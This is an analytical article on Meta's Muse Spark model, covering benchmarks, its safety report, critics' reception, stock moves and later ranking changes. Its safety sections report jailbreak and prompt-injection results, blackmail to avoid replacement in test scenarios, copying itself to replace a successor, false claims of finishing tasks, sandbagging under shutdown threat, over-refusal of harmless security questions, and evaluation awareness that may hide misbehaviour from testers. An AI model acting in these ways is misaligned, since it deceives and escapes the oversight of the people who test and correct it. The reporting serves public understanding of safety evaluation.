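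The 58 million figure is even less informative about Contemplating mode, because Artificial Analysis didn't use that mode. If 16 agents had each written as much as Muse Spark did in Thinking mode, they would have used 928 million tokens in a single round, nearly eight times as many as GPT-5.4 used. OpenAI did set a price for its own most powerful mode, GPT-5.4 Pro, at $180 per million output tokens, 12 times the price of GPT-5.4. It scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

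## How did it do on safety tests, and did it know it was being tested?

Meta also tested what Muse Spark would refuse to do, how easily people could manipulate it and whether it behaved honestly. Meta published its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on 28 April 2026, 20 days after releasing the model. Muse Spark refused dangerous requests more reliably than its main rivals, but it was easier to manipulate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its reasoning also often included statements that it was probably being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

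Meta ran some tests on the bare model and others on Meta AI, the finished product, which adds standing instructions and filters. It tested rivals' models through their APIs, without any safeguards that the developers add in their own apps. Comparisons between Meta AI and the rivals therefore tend to favour Meta.

### Weapons and hacking

Without safeguards, Muse Spark fell into Meta's "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons, meaning Meta couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. Meta tested a version without safety training on tasks based on the obstacles that usually stop attackers, and it gave possibly useful help on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and 8 of 16 biological ones. An unnamed open-weight model did about as well, with 8 chemical tasks and 9 biological ones, so similar help was already available to anyone who could download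 and run that model.

The decision to release Muse Spark therefore depended on its safeguards. On BioTIER, a set of 501 requests about dangerous pathogens and toxins, Meta AI refused 98.0%. Claude refused 95.4%, GPT-5.4 about 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 60%. In Contemplating mode, Meta AI refused 95.4%, the same as Claude, according to Meta's June report. In both modes, it refused more than 99% of requests about chemical weapons.

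The gap was much wider on 63 practical virology questions that biosecurity specialists had marked as too risky to answer. Meta AI refused 86.7% of them, Claude 47.6%, GPT-5.4 8.6% and Gemini 2.2%. Different policies may explain part of the gap, because legitimate researchers ask such questions too.

A model that refused everything would score 100% on all these tests, so Meta also measured how often the models refused harmless requests. Meta AI refused 17.6% of harmless computer security questions in Thinking mode and 30.3% in Instant mode. Claude refused 10.5%, GPT-5.4 refused 4.7% and Gemini refused 2.4%. Meta acknowledged that its filters might be too aggressive.

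Muse Spark was worse at hacking than Claude. Cybench has 40 challenges from security competitions, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or cracking a code. Muse Spark succeeded in 65.4% of single attempts, while Anthropic had reported 93% for Claude on 37 of the challenges. On CyberGym, where the model must produce an input that triggers a known kind of flaw in real software, Muse Spark scored 43.5% and Claude 66.6%. Claude scored 72.2% when Meta ran it in the same scaffold as Muse Spark, so the scaffold doesn't explain the CyberGym gap.

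A better explanation, judging by the logs, is that Muse Spark mostly read the code and guessed, while Claude built the program, watched it run and worked out why a guess had failed. This matches Muse Spark's weakness at long command-line jobs. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 single-skill challenges at least once in 20 attempts each, but it completed none of ten simulated attacks that required moving between several computers. This weakness made the model safer and was one reason Meta rated its cybersecurity risk as "moderate or lower".

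Muse Spark also helped with cyberattacks least often. Meta gave each model 600 malicious requests, such as for ransomware, and then repeated them with 22 well-known tricks for getting around refusals. For Muse Spark, at least one trick worked on 9.0% of the requests (7.2% in Contemplating mode), compared with 31.7% for Claude, 32.8% for Gemini and 59.0% for GPT-5.4. Meta cautioned that its business access to the rivals may have come with looser rules than their public apps.

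### Jailbreaks and hidden instructions

Muse Spark did worse against more determined attackers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, except for AgentHarm, where it shows the average share of a harmful task that the model completed. Lower is better for both measures.

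| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2 (jailbreaks) | 44.6 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 81.7 |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks with tools) | 26.0 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| AgentDojo (injections in office and banking tasks) | 11.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Search-PI Simple (injections in web pages) | 22.2 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 27.1 |
| Search-PI Complex (stronger injections) | 77.3 | 30.7 | 4.0 | 63.3 |
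| ART (injections, run by Gray Swan) | 6.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

StrongREJECT v2 has 202 harmful requests. Meta tried each one directly, then with fixed templates, then with strategies modelled on human attackers. Finally, another AI model conversed with the target and adapted to its answers. Meta stopped testing a request once an attack worked, so the 44.6% is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. Muse Spark did about as well as GPT-5.4 until the last stage, where it did worse.

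Meta AI did worse than the bare model, at 52.0%, despite its filters. Meta traced this mainly to the product's standing instructions, which made the model more willing to comply. The figure was 63% before Meta revised those instructions. Human testers from Handshake AI had less success, breaking through in 9 of 58 attempts at first and in 2 of 34 after Meta made repairs.

Prompt injection was Muse Spark's clearest weakness. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, a single attack was more than five times as likely to work on Muse Spark as on GPT-5.4 or Gemini. With 100 different attacks per target, at least one succeeded in 66.6% of cases against Muse Spark and 21.7% against Claude, the most resistant model, so none of the four was safe against a persistent attacker.

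Meta called most of these results a baseline for future products because Meta AI couldn't yet send emails or move money. That is fair for AgentDojo, but Meta AI could already search the web, so the two Search-PI tests were relevant at launch. The argument also holds only while Meta controls which tools the model can use, and in July Meta opened the next version to outside developers.

### Honesty and cheating

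Muse Spark looked honest in most of Meta's own tests. In MASK, a model is asked a question neutrally and then again under pressure to lie. Muse Spark was honest in 89.1% of cases, close to GPT-5.4's 90.3% and ahead of Claude's 83.4% and Gemini's 44.1%. In Contemplating mode, its score fell to 82.5%, about level with Claude's. On DeceptionBench, where users ask for help deceiving someone, Muse Spark complied in 1.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude complied slightly less often, and Gemini complied in 25.7% of cases.

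Reward hacking means satisfying the scoring rule without doing the task. ImpossibleBench tests for it with programming tasks that include one deliberately wrong check, so a model can pass only by cheating. Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 never cheated, while Claude cheated 2.9% of the time and Gemini 11.8%. Muse Spark's lead over Claude is uncertain because Meta used 100 tasks, and a model that cheats 3% of the time would complete 100 tasks without cheating about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

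Muse Spark behaved much worse in Agentic Misalignment, a set of 234 scenarios in which the model manages a company's email and learns that the company will replace it or change its goals. The model can prevent this only by doing harm, such as blackmailing someone. Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7% of cases and Gemini in 51.5%, while Claude and GPT-5.4 never did.

### What Apollo Research found

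Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's), examined Muse Spark independently. According to *Scheming research*, its page of findings on each model, Apollo tested for sabotage, covert actions, disabling oversight, deliberate underperformance and attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere. The main finding was that Muse Spark had "the highest rate of evaluation awareness we have observed to date".

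Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Meta reported that, in the reasoning Muse Spark wrote before acting, the model often called scenarios "alignment tests", named organizations such as Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation. Neither Meta nor Apollo published a figure for how often this happened.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by Apollo's head, gives some idea of how common test awareness can be. In an experimental model that Apollo had studied with OpenAI, awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of training. Those figures come from a different set of tests, so Muse Spark's rate could be higher or lower.

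Apollo's ranking may also leave out Claude Opus 4.6, one of Muse Spark's closest rivals, because Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of it. A model that notices a test but doesn't say so in its reasoning would appear unaware, so Muse Spark may have mentioned tests more often than other models without being better at recognizing them.

Another of Meta's experiments supports this possibility. When Meta showed the models safety tests and asked whether they were tests, Muse Spark said yes 43% of the time, GPT-5.4 44% and Gemini 90%. This experiment has its own flaw, because a model that called everything a test would score 100%. Still, it gives no sign that Muse Spark was unusually good at spotting tests.

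Apollo also found that Muse Spark behaved badly in some tests, even though it often mentioned tests. When it had a goal but no strong push to pursue it, it acted covertly in 8% of cases on average. On impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed to have finished 30% of the time, despite its clean record on ImpossibleBench. Under strong pressure to reach its goal, it often copied itself to another server and replaced the model meant to succeed it.

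Apollo warned that "genuine alignment" was hard to separate from "strategic evaluation gaming" in these results. Experiments on other models suggest that the concern is justified. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

### Meta's follow-up

Meta then checked its own tests of model behaviour by using an AI model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for any suspicion of being tested. It found some in 10.9% of cases on average. The rate was 17.6% on public benchmarks and 1.0% on tests that Meta had kept private, though the report's summary gives these rates as 19.8% and 2.0%. Meta suggested that the model had read about the public tests during training, or that the private ones seemed more realistic.

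Meta next compared the answers that showed suspicion with those that didn't. It reported a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations and concluded that there was "limited evidence" of an effect. That fraction makes the effect look rarer than the data show. The detailed results cover only nine evaluations, and in four of them Muse Spark expressed suspicion in 45 answers or fewer, too few to reveal anything but a large effect. The other five are more informative:

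| Test and what it measures | Answers with suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench: declined an unanswerable question | 100 of 1,178 | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv without its images: invented an answer | 208 of 2,978 | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval: obeyed the right instruction in a conflict | 621 of 9,131 | 87% | 82% |
| DeceptionBench: helped to deceive | 321 of 898 | 1% | 2% |
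| DeceptionBench, longer conversations: helped to deceive | 212 of 595 | 2% | 2% |

Only the first three differences are significant, and in each case Muse Spark behaved better when it suspected a test. On DeceptionBench it behaved so well overall that there was little room for improvement.

The comparison can't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, because an obviously faulty question is both easier to recognize as a test and easier to decline. Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would have changed the overall scores only slightly. On AbstentionBench, the 8.5% of answers that showed suspicion scored about 25 points higher, which adds roughly two points to the total. Even with those points, Muse Spark's score of 59.1% was the lowest of the four models.

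These estimates count only suspicion that the model states in its reasoning. Suppose a model lies 10% of the time in normal use but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 36% of test cases, testers will see it lie 6.4% of the time. If it recognizes 90% of them but rarely says so in its reasoning, testers will see it lie only 1% of the time and have little reason to doubt the result. In a separate Scale AI test, monitoring Muse Spark's reasoning missed 25% of its harmful choices. Apollo Research argued in a governance paper that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness that its reasoning doesn't show.

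Meta decided that none of this should block the release, because it had found almost no suspicion by the model that it was being tested in the tests that determined the launch. The highest rate in its tests of chemical and biological knowledge was 2.1%, and it found none in four tests of whether the model refused dangerous requests. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the refusal results, since a single request for help with a weapon looks much the same in a test as in real use. The argument is weaker for honesty and for long tasks with tools, where a test scenario can look artificial.

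### What this means for other scores

Evaluation awareness matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave. A model may be honest in a test only because it recognizes the test, so Muse Spark's good results on deception are weaker evidence about everyday use than they appear.

Scores for coding or reading charts are different, because knowing that it is being tested doesn't tell a model how to write a working program or what number a chart shows. A model might work a little more carefully in a test, but the more obvious danger is that it will do worse on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, calls this sandbagging and distinguishes it from a model pretending to be safer than it is.

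Meta found slight signs of sandbagging. When it told Muse Spark that showing too much knowledge of biology could get it shut down, the model's scores on chemical and biological questions fell by an average of 3.6 points, while its general knowledge scores didn't change. When Apollo spelled out how the results would affect the model's release, Muse Spark underperformed in 32% of cases, though Apollo couldn't tell whether evaluation awareness was the reason. Sandbagging lowers a model's scores, so it can't explain a score that seems too high.

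Memorized answers can raise benchmark scores. If Muse Spark recognized public benchmarks because it had read about them in training, it may also have seen some of their questions. The rates at which it suspected a test don't show that it had, since an article about a benchmark needn't contain the answers. The problem isn't limited to Muse Spark. Meta noticed that Claude and Gemini sometimes seemed to recall the winning solutions on a set of machine learning competitions. Muse Spark's score on CritPt, the physics test that is hardest to memorize, is better evidence about memorization than any of these awareness results.

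## Why did some call the model a disappointment?

The most specific criticism of Muse Spark came from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, on which the model had done badly. Hours after the launch, he called it a "disappointment" on X and wrote that Meta had "overoptimized" it for public benchmark numbers "at the detriment of everything else", according to TelecomLive's *Meta AI head Alexandr Wang to everyone calling Muse Spark AI model*. Other critics objected to Meta's spending, how it presented its results, or its decision to keep the weights closed. Many people who praised the model were looking at the same scores.

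### Chollet's exchange with Wang

Alexandr Wang replied that Meta was "quite upfront" about the model's poor performance on ARC-AGI-2. This is mostly fair, because Meta published the low score itself when it could have left the test out. But it hadn't listed abstract puzzles among the model's weaknesses.

Still, Wang's reply doesn't answer Chollet's main objection, which was to a pattern of a model doing well on familiar tests and badly on one that requires it to learn something new. Wang conceded part of this by agreeing that the ARC-AGI-2 score was low, but he didn't explain the pattern.

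Chollet wasn't a neutral judge of which test matters most, since he introduced the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure "skill acquisition efficiency", or how well a system learns new tasks. Someone who wants a model to read charts has little reason to give the puzzles as much weight as he does. But his criticism is more useful than most launch-day criticism because readers can check its predictions against the published scores.

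### Did Meta tune the model to benchmarks?

A company can tune a model to benchmarks in several ways. It can train on the test questions, so the model recites answers. It can train heavily on similar problems, which is legitimate but may leave the model worse at other things. It can also choose flattering versions and settings, as Meta did with Llama 4. Chollet's word "overoptimized" best fits heavy training on similar problems.

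A model trained this way should do better on well-known public tests than on new, private or unusual ones. For every test except CritPt, the table compares Muse Spark with the best of its three main rivals. For CritPt, it gives Muse Spark's rank among all the models Artificial Analysis had tested.

| Test | Questions | Score that tuning predicts | Muse Spark's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | High | 4.8 points behind |
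| SWE-Bench Verified (bug fixing) | Public | High | 3.4 points behind |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | Public | High | 16.1 points behind |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | Public | High | 3.6 points ahead |
| HealthBench Hard (health advice) | Public | High | 2.7 points ahead |
| CritPt (research physics) | New, with secret answers | Low | Fifth-best score recorded |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Public but unusual | High or low | 34 points behind |

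Muse Spark's results on charts and health advice fit the charge of tuning, but its results on science, bug fixing and the command line don't. Trailing rivals on a public test doesn't rule out tuning, since a weak model may need a lot of it just to come fourth. CritPt is better evidence against it, because Muse Spark did about as well there as its overall score would suggest.

Muse Spark's ARC-AGI-2 result supports Chollet's criticism less than it first appears to. The four companies whose models Meta chose for comparison had all reported ARC-AGI scores in 2025, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a competition built around the puzzles. ARC-AGI scores were therefore well known, and Meta tested Muse Spark on the public puzzles. A lab obsessed with public benchmark scores should have made sure its model did well on this test.

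Meta's rivals may have put more work into ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* described a system that, according to its developer, Poetiq, beat the average human on the benchmark. Poetiq built it from existing models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, and put them in a loop that proposes a solution, evaluates feedback and refines the answer. Targeted engineering can therefore raise a score on these puzzles without a better underlying model. If Google and OpenAI also trained their models on similar puzzles, Muse Spark's low score would be a sign that Meta had tuned less for this benchmark than they had.

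*ARC Prize 2025* also makes the charge less specific to Meta. It argues that frontier models in general reason well only within the limits of their knowledge, and that this has led to "new forms of benchmark contamination". Muse Spark would stand out as a disappointment only if Meta had gone further than its rivals, and one low score can't establish that.

Tests by outsiders offer a check on flattering settings. Their scores for Muse Spark were lower than Meta's on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, and higher on MMMU-Pro and SWE-Bench Pro. Taking the four differences in that order, the average is:

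(−2.9 − 1.1 + 0.1 + 2.6) / 4 ≈ −0.3

The SWE-Bench Pro result came from Scale AI, which Meta partly owns. Without that result, the average drop is 1.3 points. This drop looks nothing like what happened to Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, though Muse Spark could still have memorized answers.

The charge of overoptimization is strongest for health advice, where Muse Spark's lead looks like the effect of training data that Meta selected with physicians. But training a model to ask about danger signs should improve its advice to real people as well as its score. Calling this overoptimization would require evidence that it made Muse Spark worse at something else.

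The published scores can't show whether that happened, because "everything else" includes ordinary use, which they don't measure. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, came closest to Chollet's view, suspecting that the benchmark scores overstated how useful the model was in practice. Williams thought Meta's new team was still behind Anthropic and OpenAI at post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's character and resourcefulness. Williams also thought Meta's "metrics-obsessed culture" might help it catch up but would be a poor guide once it had. Still, Williams described the first reviews as mostly positive, or at least less harsh than those of Llama 4.

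The suspicion is plausible because benchmarks had become a poor way to tell leading models apart. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026. Their main scores were too close to show which was better, and people learned which model suited them by using both, especially on long agentic tasks. Few developers could try Muse Spark this way in April because it had no public API, so the part of Chollet's charge that would have mattered most to users was also the hardest to check.

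### Other explanations for the weak agentic results

Muse Spark did well on exam questions but badly on long agentic tasks. Tuning for benchmarks does not explain this gap, though it could easily seem to. The main agentic benchmarks are also public, so a company seeking high scores would have tuned for them too.

Muse Spark's small size may partly explain the disappointment, since small models generally make more mistakes, and these add up over a long task. But size can't explain why the model did no better than GPT-5.4 Nano on SWE-Bench Pro.

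Training priorities may matter more. *Life After Llama* describes the physicians' health data and the penalty on long reasoning, both of which make sense for a free assistant that has to answer huge numbers of people quickly. The penalty could also discourage a model from checking its work. Suppose again that a correct answer earns 1 point and that every 1,000 tokens cost 0.01. An agent can finish a job in 10,000 tokens with a 60% chance of success, or spend 5,000 more on testing the result and raise that chance to 64%:

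without testing: 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50

with testing: 0.64 − 0.15 = 0.49

Training would then favour an agent that skips the test, even though that agent fails more often. This would fit Muse Spark's tendency to guess in Meta's hacking tests instead of running the program. The link is speculative, because Meta demonstrated the penalty mainly on mathematics problems and didn't publish how it trained the model for agentic work. If the link is real, Meta gave up some agentic ability for speed, which is reasonable for a WhatsApp chatbot but bad for a programmer's assistant.

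### Complaints about ambition, presentation and access

Tangermann's article had the harshest headline, that the model "flops compared to virtually all rivals". But only three companies had a better model on the Intelligence Index, and Tangermann mentions in the article that Artificial Analysis had placed Muse Spark in its top five. Tangermann's point about ambition was better, since the uses Meta advertised included counting the calories in a cup of white rice and planning a family trip to Florida, neither of which felt cutting-edge in 2026.

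Gizmodo's *Meta’s First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn’t Exactly Spark Joy* described Muse Spark as a significant leap that put Meta "back in the mix" on most major benchmarks, although the model rarely challenged for first place. It said Meta had spent billions of dollars and gone through a good deal of staff turnover to move from being out of the race to "competing for also-ran status". Gizmodo advised readers to distrust the figures because of accusations about Meta's earlier benchmarks and the lack of a research paper. It also doubted that people would trust Meta with their health data, which could limit the practical value of the model's best result.

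Some users objected to the design of Meta's results table. On launch day, a member of r/ClaudeCode, a Reddit forum for users of Anthropic's coding tool, complained that Meta had printed all of Muse Spark's numbers in blue, "even though they are worse than the comparisons". Another called it a "chart crime", according to *Meta just dropped a new coding model (Spark Muse)*, a summary of the discussion. Readers often take a coloured number to mean the best score in its row, so someone skimming the table could have thought Muse Spark led in every row, even though all the figures were there.

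The forum was not a neutral audience, and many of the comments were about Meta as a company. In the most popular reply quoted in the summary, which had 179 votes, a member wrote that Claude Opus could score worse than its rivals on benchmarks and still beat them at actual coding. The member who criticized the table also called image understanding Muse Spark's best feature.

Muse Spark's closed weights would have disappointed developers who had built on Meta's downloadable Llama models, even if the model had come first on every test. One reply asked, "Where are the weights?" The closed weights and restricted API also made it harder for outsiders to refute Chollet's charge.

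### The case that Meta was back

Artificial Analysis, which had run its own tests, announced that "Meta is back". Kahn called the model "competitive but not dominant", which fits the scores better than either "flops" or "Meta is back". The New York Times reported that Muse Spark was nearly as good as the leading models and far better than Meta's earlier ones at writing and reasoning, according to a summary in Yahoo Finance's *Can Muse Spark Supercharge Meta Platforms (META)'s Ad Business?*. Meta made the fairly modest claim to Axios that the model "significantly narrows" the gap with its rivals, which is true on both the Intelligence Index and Epoch AI's index.

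Gizmodo and Kahn both reported that Muse Spark was competitive on many tests, that it trailed in coding and agentic work, and that Meta's history was a reason for caution. They disagreed mainly about whether becoming competitive again was an achievement for Meta.

The public was curious enough to push the Meta AI app from 57th to fifth place in the US App Store within 24 hours, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. A free app in the news can attract many downloads whatever its quality, so the jump is better evidence of Meta's reach than of what people thought of the model's answers. That reach was part of the optimists' case. *Meta races to catch up to AI giants with new model* (Rao, 2026) reported that some analysts wondered whether Meta had already fallen too far behind, but it also pointed to the huge audience of Meta's apps and the company's long success in selling advertisements.

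### What investors made of it

Meta's shares closed at $612.42 on the day of the launch, up 6.5% from $575.05. They had reached $629.95 during the day, a gain of 9.5%, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Trading 6.5% Higher*. Reports of the rise range from 6% to 9%, largely because journalists checked the price at different times. Roshan (2026) wrote *Meta stock rockets 9% after unveiling new AI model 'Muse Spark'* around midday, and by the close the shares had lost about a third of the day's highest gain.

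Much of the rise had nothing to do with Muse Spark. The United States and Iran had just agreed to a two-week ceasefire, and by the time of Roshan's report the S&P 500 was up 2.6%. Meta's shares normally move about 1.31 times as much as the market, by MarketBeat's figure, so a market gain of that size would by itself suggest a rise of:

1.31 × 2.6% ≈ 3.4%

That leaves about 3 percentage points, worth roughly $45 billion at Meta's size, for everything specific to the company or its industry. The model was probably the largest factor, but technology shares did especially well that day. MarketBeat also cited OpenAI's closure of Sora, a video app that competed with Meta's short videos. The estimate is rough because the market's gain was measured earlier in the day than Meta's closing price.

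Bank analysts were positive, but most had been already. *Time To Buy META Stock?* (Malik, 2026) reported that Justin Post of Bank of America repeated a "buy" rating and a target price of $885, 44.5% above the closing price. The bank noted that the model had come out earlier than the press had predicted. The investment bank Piper Sandler saw substantive progress towards a competitive product. MarketBeat counted 42 of 50 analysts who rated the shares a buy or strong buy, many of them since January.

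Investors were also judging Muse Spark by a different standard from Chollet's. Shareholders can profit if it keeps people in Meta's apps for longer and helps sell advertisements, even if it does poorly on coloured-grid puzzles. Meta's shares had been down about 13% for the year before the launch, so even modest reassurance could lift them. Investors' reaction is therefore not evidence of how good the model was.

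### Judging one score by four standards

Muse Spark was a clear success compared with Meta's previous models, but Llama 4 was easy to beat. Two months later, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) still called the new model Meta's "most credible AI model yet", but it also quoted a former Meta AI employee who said that Zuckerberg and Wang had "set a pretty low bar for Muse Spark internally and externally".

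Muse Spark ranked a respectable fourth among the leading models of April, but its timing made that rank look worse. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview the day before, and Williams wrote that it overshadowed Meta's release.

Muse Spark looks worse when judged against Meta's spending. Besides paying billions for its stake in Scale AI, Meta had hired more than 50 researchers by August 2025, and it reportedly offered one 24-year-old $250 million. Anyone who compared those sums with fourth place could reasonably feel let down. But the spending wasn't only for Muse Spark. Meta still owns the stake, and the researchers and data centres will also serve later models. The spending is a fair standard for Zuckerberg's whole AI programme, of which Muse Spark was only the first product. Zuckerberg may have had his own doubts about that programme. Kahn reported that in March Meta set up a separate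 AI engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice president outside Wang's lab, and that many people saw this as a hedge.

The word "superintelligence" in the lab's name may also have contributed to the disappointment. It usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything, and both Tangermann and Gizmodo used it in their headlines. Meta didn't claim that Muse Spark was superintelligent and presented it as the first rung of a "scaling ladder" towards larger models. An assistant that estimates calories would have seemed absurd to a reader who took the name as a promise. But GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 weren't superintelligent either, so that standard can't explain why Muse Spark in particular should count as a disappointment.

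## How long did fourth place last, and did later models bear out Meta's promise?

Muse Spark was the fourth-best model on the Intelligence Index for eight days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Meta caught up later in the year with other models. It updated Muse Spark three times between July and September, and in October it released a larger model, Muse Wonder, which tied for second place.

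### The ranking in April

Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April, but few people could use it and Artificial Analysis apparently didn't count it. Artificial Analysis didn't list it among the models ahead of Muse Spark on 8 April, or mention it in posts about the top of the ranking later that month. If Mythos had been counted, Muse Spark would probably have started in fifth place. In June Artificial Analysis described Claude Fable 5 as the first Mythos-class model open to the public, and that model led the index by four points.

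Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57, four points more than Opus 4.6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were then tied for first. A week later, GPT-5.5 broke the tie with a score of 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026).

At the end of April, Muse Spark was sixth with its original 52 points, or seventh counting the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It may also have been behind Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which The Decoder listed just before it when describing a chart of the ranking. The two were very close, since both scored 43 on the next version of the index. Meta was therefore fourth or fifth among companies.

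Muse Spark fell much further in May. On 7 June, just before the tests changed, MEO Advisors listed 12 models, from seven companies, that had scored higher than its 52.2. The newcomers included models from Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi.

### Why 52 became 43 and then 31

Artificial Analysis later gave the same April model 43 points and then an estimated 31. The model hadn't changed, but the tests had.

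The first drop came with version 4.1 of the index, in June. Artificial Analysis replaced the customer service test with a harder one about banking, and the command-line test with a newer set of tasks. It introduced new judges for GDPval-AA, the office work test, and a new scale on which human experts score 1000. It dropped IFBench, the test of following precise instructions, because the leading models' scores had become too similar. It also raised the weight of agentic tasks from 25% to 34%.

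The effect of these changes on Muse Spark can be estimated from the published weights and from scores in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Each entry below is a category's weight multiplied by the model's score in it:

| Category | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 25% × 60 = 15.1 | 34% × 27 = 9.1 | −6.0 |
| Coding | 25% × 47.5 = 11.9 | 24% × 59 = 14.2 | +2.3 |
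| General | 25% × 54 = 13.6 | 18% × 49 = 8.9 | −4.7 |
| Scientific Reasoning | 25% × 46 = 11.6 | 24% × 45 = 10.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | 52.2 | 43.0 | −9.2 |

The figures for agents are the total minus the other categories. The version 4.0 column also assumes that the parts of the General and science categories counted equally.

The agents score fell by more than half, largely because of the new banking test. Muse Spark passed 91.5% of the old customer service tasks, while even its successor passed only 25% of the banking tasks. The coding score rose because the new command-line test has a wider mix of tasks and allows up to 250 rounds of commands instead of 100. Muse Spark itself had not changed, but someone comparing scores from the two versions would conclude that it had become better at coding and much worse at agentic work.

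Its rivals' scores also fell, but by different amounts:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 51 |
| Muse Spark | 52.2 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had been practically tied, and now they were five points apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved from just below Muse Spark to just above it. So no fixed correction can convert old scores into new ones. Subtracting nine points would work for Muse Spark but would put GPT-5.5 four points too low.

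Muse Spark 1.1 scored eight points higher than Muse Spark on the same version of the index. Muse Spark's 52 in April and Muse Spark 1.1's 51 in July came from different versions, so it is easy to misread them as a slight decline.

The drop to 31 followed more changes in September. Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, which simulates multi-week business projects, and GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents. It removed GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. It then replaced the command-line test again and swapped the banking test for AutomationBench-AA, in which a model works across simulated business software. By then the firm had dropped the three tests on which the April model had scored highest.

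Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the score of 31 as an estimate under version 4.3.2 until the model is properly evaluated. It also lists no public API for the April model. The 31 is therefore weaker evidence than the scores of 52 and 43, which came from tests.

Even a change in grading can move a model's score. On 6 August Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1, which used a newer AI model to grade three of the tests and fixed grading errors in the banking tasks. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had released the day before, gained 2.7 points, rising from 54 to 57. Its banking score rose from 27% to 35%.

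### Meta's promise

Meta had presented the April model as proof that a new training method worked. It said the method could reach the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation, and that larger models would follow. *Life After Llama* summarized Meta's position as a claim that the April model validated a redesign the larger models would build on.

If the method kept its advantage at larger scales, Meta could expect a much better model for the same computation. But an advantage at Maverick's level might shrink higher up. Suppose that the old method needs 10 units of computation to reach that level and the new one needs 1. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in computation adds 10 points of capability with the old method but only 8 with the new one. The computation needed to get 20 points above Maverick would then be:

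old method: 10 × 10^(20/10) = 1,000 units

new method: 1 × 10^(20/8) ≈ 316 units

The new method would still be more efficient, but by a factor of about three instead of ten. Maverick was far behind the best models of April 2026, so a comparison at its level is weak evidence about efficiency at the frontier.

### Three updates in eight weeks

On 9 July, three months after the April launch, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, and most outside developers could apply to use a Muse model for the first time. But the API was a preview limited to the United States, with a waiting list, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, noted that Meta compared the new model with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't say how it compared with their latest.

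Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August and 1.3 on 2 September. The table lists their scores in two columns because the graders changed between the two releases.

| Model | Version 4.1 (August) | Version 4.1.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.0 (the April model) | 43 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 53 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra-high reasoning | – | 61 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum reasoning | – | 62 |

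At its maximum setting, Muse Spark 1.3 tied with Claude Fable 5 for third place, behind Claude Fable 5.1, with 66 points, and Claude Opus 5, with 63. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that Meta had reached the frontier, about 14 months after Zuckerberg promised in his memo to get there "in the next year or so". But at first only some of Meta's partners could use the maximum setting. The version available to other customers scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6.

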